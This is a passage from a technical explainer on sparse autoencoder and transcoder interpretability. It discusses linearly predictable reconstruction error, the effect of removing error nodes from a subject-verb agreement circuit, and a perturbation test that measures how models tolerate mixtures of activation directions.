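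Latents could reduce either part of the error. If features are missing, existing latents can lower the error by taking on pieces of them, as in hedging. A correction term in the strict sense would cancel the SAE's own mistakes. These mistakes stay about the same size in wider dictionaries, which suggests that the extra latents don't remove many of them overall. But these are the mistakes left after any corrections, so a dictionary could contain many correction terms and still have them.

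The size of the leftover error doesn't measure how strongly training pushes latents to absorb it, because a strong sparsity constraint can prevent them from absorbing some of it.

A skip transcoder should have hardly any of the linearly predictable part. When training has found the best skip matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ and output bias for its latents, no small change to them can lower the squared error, which requires

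$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\,x^\top] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

When both conditions hold, no linear map from $x$ can predict the error on the training text. Latents in a skip transcoder therefore have no linear error to absorb, which is consistent with their slightly higher explanation scores, though the latents' own errors remain. Engels and colleagues tested only SAEs, so we don't know how much of a plain transcoder's error is linearly predictable.

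### Removing error nodes from a circuit

Researchers can test whether the model needs the information in the error by removing the error. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, and treated both latents and errors as nodes in a circuit.

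They scored each circuit by its faithfulness. Let $m(C)$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb when every node outside circuit $C$ is set to its average value, $m(M)$ the preference of the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every node is set to its average. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit that performs as well as the whole model scores 1. SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favors the SAEs, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron.

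When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream error nodes, performance collapsed, and even large circuits couldn't fully restore it. Removing the MLP and attention error nodes did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which tests a different way of finding circuits, reports the same pattern. These errors made up only 1–15% of the variance of the vectors, so errors that account for little variance can still greatly affect performance.

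The milder result is more relevant to transcoders because a transcoder's error concerns only what one MLP layer adds, while a residual-stream SAE has to pass on everything the model has computed so far. However, the transcoder still has a different target, and nobody has repeated this experiment with transcoder errors.

Removing the error nodes may do damage simply because later layers receive unfamiliar vectors, so the damage doesn't prove that the nodes hold specific facts about grammar. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Later work found that this gap disappeared when the comparison used differences between two real activations instead of random directions.

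Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. But correction terms shrink the error nodes without making the circuit easier to understand, so the measure is only useful alongside a test of the latents themselves.

### Testing directions by disturbing the model

The perturbation test that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published in June 2026 checks whether the model treats a direction as special, without using a description of the direction. It measures the breaking angle, which is how far an early-layer vector must be rotated towards a direction before the vector near the end of the model changes by more than a set amount. The test compares the breaking angles for two separate directions with those for mixtures of the two.

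Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the breaking angles for the two directions, and let $\varphi$ set the mixture, from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the breaking angle $\alpha$ of each mixture with

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^{p} = 1$$

The further $p$ is above 2, the better the model tolerates mixtures, once each direction is scaled by its own breaking angle. When both pure directions have the same breaking angle, an even mixture needs a disturbance larger by a factor of

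$$2^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

For $p=2.3$ this is about 1.05, and it cannot exceed 1.41. The measured effect is therefore only about 5%, though it appeared in all six models when the directions came from pairs of contrasting prompts. The table gives the results for all types of direction in Gemma 2 9B.

| Type of direction | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
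| The 33 most active latents of one SAE | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen to have a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The differences between randomly paired texts are the strictest control. They come from real activations and use the same averaging as the contrasts between matched prompts, but the texts in a pair don't differ by any particular concept. Their low $p$ suggests that the concept matters, not just that the direction comes from the model's activations. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrast directions towards random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

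They also used a toy model whose true features are known, a two-layer network with 1,024 neurons that removes noise from 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Along true features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, it was 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values for real models. The directions tested in real models could therefore be imperfect copies of features that the model protects more strongly. But the toy model is structured very differently from a language model, so the match may be a coincidence.

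Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that a $p$ above 2 could have explanations other than error correction. The model could have learned to be robust for some other reason, or it could be pulling unusual vectors back towards familiar ones without treating any fixed direction as a feature.

For now, the test can't sort individual latents into features and correction terms. Each $p$ belongs to a pair of directions, so a low value doesn't identify which of the two caused it. Testing one latent against many well-understood directions could help, but even the average over 33 latents has an interval from 2.14 to 2.47, and a single latent's result would be much less certain. Those 33 were also the most active latents of a single SAE in an early layer, so the result provides little evidence about rare latents and none about transcoders.

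A high $p$ wouldn't settle whether a latent is an interpretable feature or a correction term either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. The test also doesn't use the encoder, so a correction term that writes along a real feature's direction would pass even if it were active on unrelated inputs such as legal text, recipes and chess notation.
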